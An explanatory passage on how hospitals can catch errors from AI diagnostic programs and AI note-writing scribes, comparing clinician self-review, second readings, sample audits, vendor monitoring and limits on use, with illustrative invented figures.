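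Deciding before seeing the program's answer did not stop many clinicians in the Milan mammography experiment and the heart sound experiment from giving up correct answers. The radiologist in this example might find the nodule, see the program's all-clear and delete the finding. Recording the first opinion is still useful because the hospital can later count how often its radiologists do this. The final report alone would show only that the radiologist and the program agree.

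The hospital could also send every disagreement to a second radiologist, who reads the scan without knowing either answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, second readings of the 178 disagreements would take about 15 hours at five minutes each. They would prevent about seven more errors than always following the program, so preventing each additional error would take about two hours of a radiologist's time. That may be worth it for cancer, but probably not for a minor finding that the patient's next visit will reveal.

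The last person who might catch the miss that week is the doctor who ordered the scan. They don't read CT images, but they know that the patient has lost weight and is coughing up blood. A normal report should look odd to them, and they can ask for another reading. To do that, they need to know that the report doesn't settle the question. The radiologist also needs to know about the symptoms, which take a minute to add to the request.

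### Dividing the checking

The doctor and the radiologist can each check only their own cases. A hospital can add a second review of a sample, monitor the tool centrally or limit where clinicians use it. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 AI-drafted notes a month and 150 of the drafts contain an important error. Clinicians spend two minutes on each and correct half of the faulty ones. (All of these figures are invented.)

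| Arrangement | What the checker needs | Time per month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clinician reviews their own notes | A fresh memory of the visit | 33 hours | 75 notes corrected, 75 still wrong |
| A colleague also reviews 50 signed notes | The recording and the original draft | 12.5 more hours, at 15 minutes each | About 4 more corrected, and an estimate of how many remain wrong |
| The hospital or maker monitors the scribe | Data on many notes and software versions | Depends on the system | Patterns found, few notes corrected in time |
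| The hospital limits use | Knowledge of where errors cluster | The time to write those notes by hand | Some errors prevented altogether |

Only individual review can regularly correct a specific draft before anyone uses it, so the other methods can't replace it. It also takes the most time, though this is easy to overlook because the time is spent in scattered two-minute checks.

Second review of a sample measures how well the clinicians' own review works, though it is a very inefficient way to correct notes. By comparing the draft, the signed note and the recording, the colleague can see which errors the clinician removed and which got through. One month's sample gives only a rough estimate. If 4 of 50 notes are wrong, the true share could be from about 2% to 19%, so the clinic should combine several months. The clinic also has to keep the recordings for the sampled notes after the clinician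 signs, which NHS England allows for monitoring.

Random sampling works much less well for scans than for notes, because missed cancers are much rarer than errors in notes. The hospital has to rely more on patient follow-up to find missed cancers.

Makers can find rare faults that no single hospital would recognise. If an AI scribe confuses two drug names in one note in 5,000, a hospital with 12,000 notes a year will have two or three such errors, while a maker with a million notes will have 200. But patients' later results stay with the hospital, so the maker may never learn what was true in each case, and it needs hospitals to report errors that look like isolated slips. The maker also has a commercial interest in what it finds, so hospitals need their own figures to check the maker's.

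Limits on use have the advantage of not depending on anyone's attention. A clinic could switch off the examination section for telephone consultations, so the scribe would have nowhere to put an invented examination. The clinic could also keep AI from drafting replies to messages that mention chest pain or a vomiting child. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* (2026), which ranks overreliance on AI in diagnosis as the year's top patient safety concern, recommends clear policies on use and a record of when AI informed a diagnosis.

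A limit can also remove something useful. Johns Hopkins, for example, could hide its mammography program's ratings for women who have had breast surgery or a biopsy clip, which would spare radiologists many false alarms. But 17 of the women in this group with elevated ratings had cancer. Before making such a rule, the hospital would need to know how many of those cancers the radiologists would have found without the ratings.
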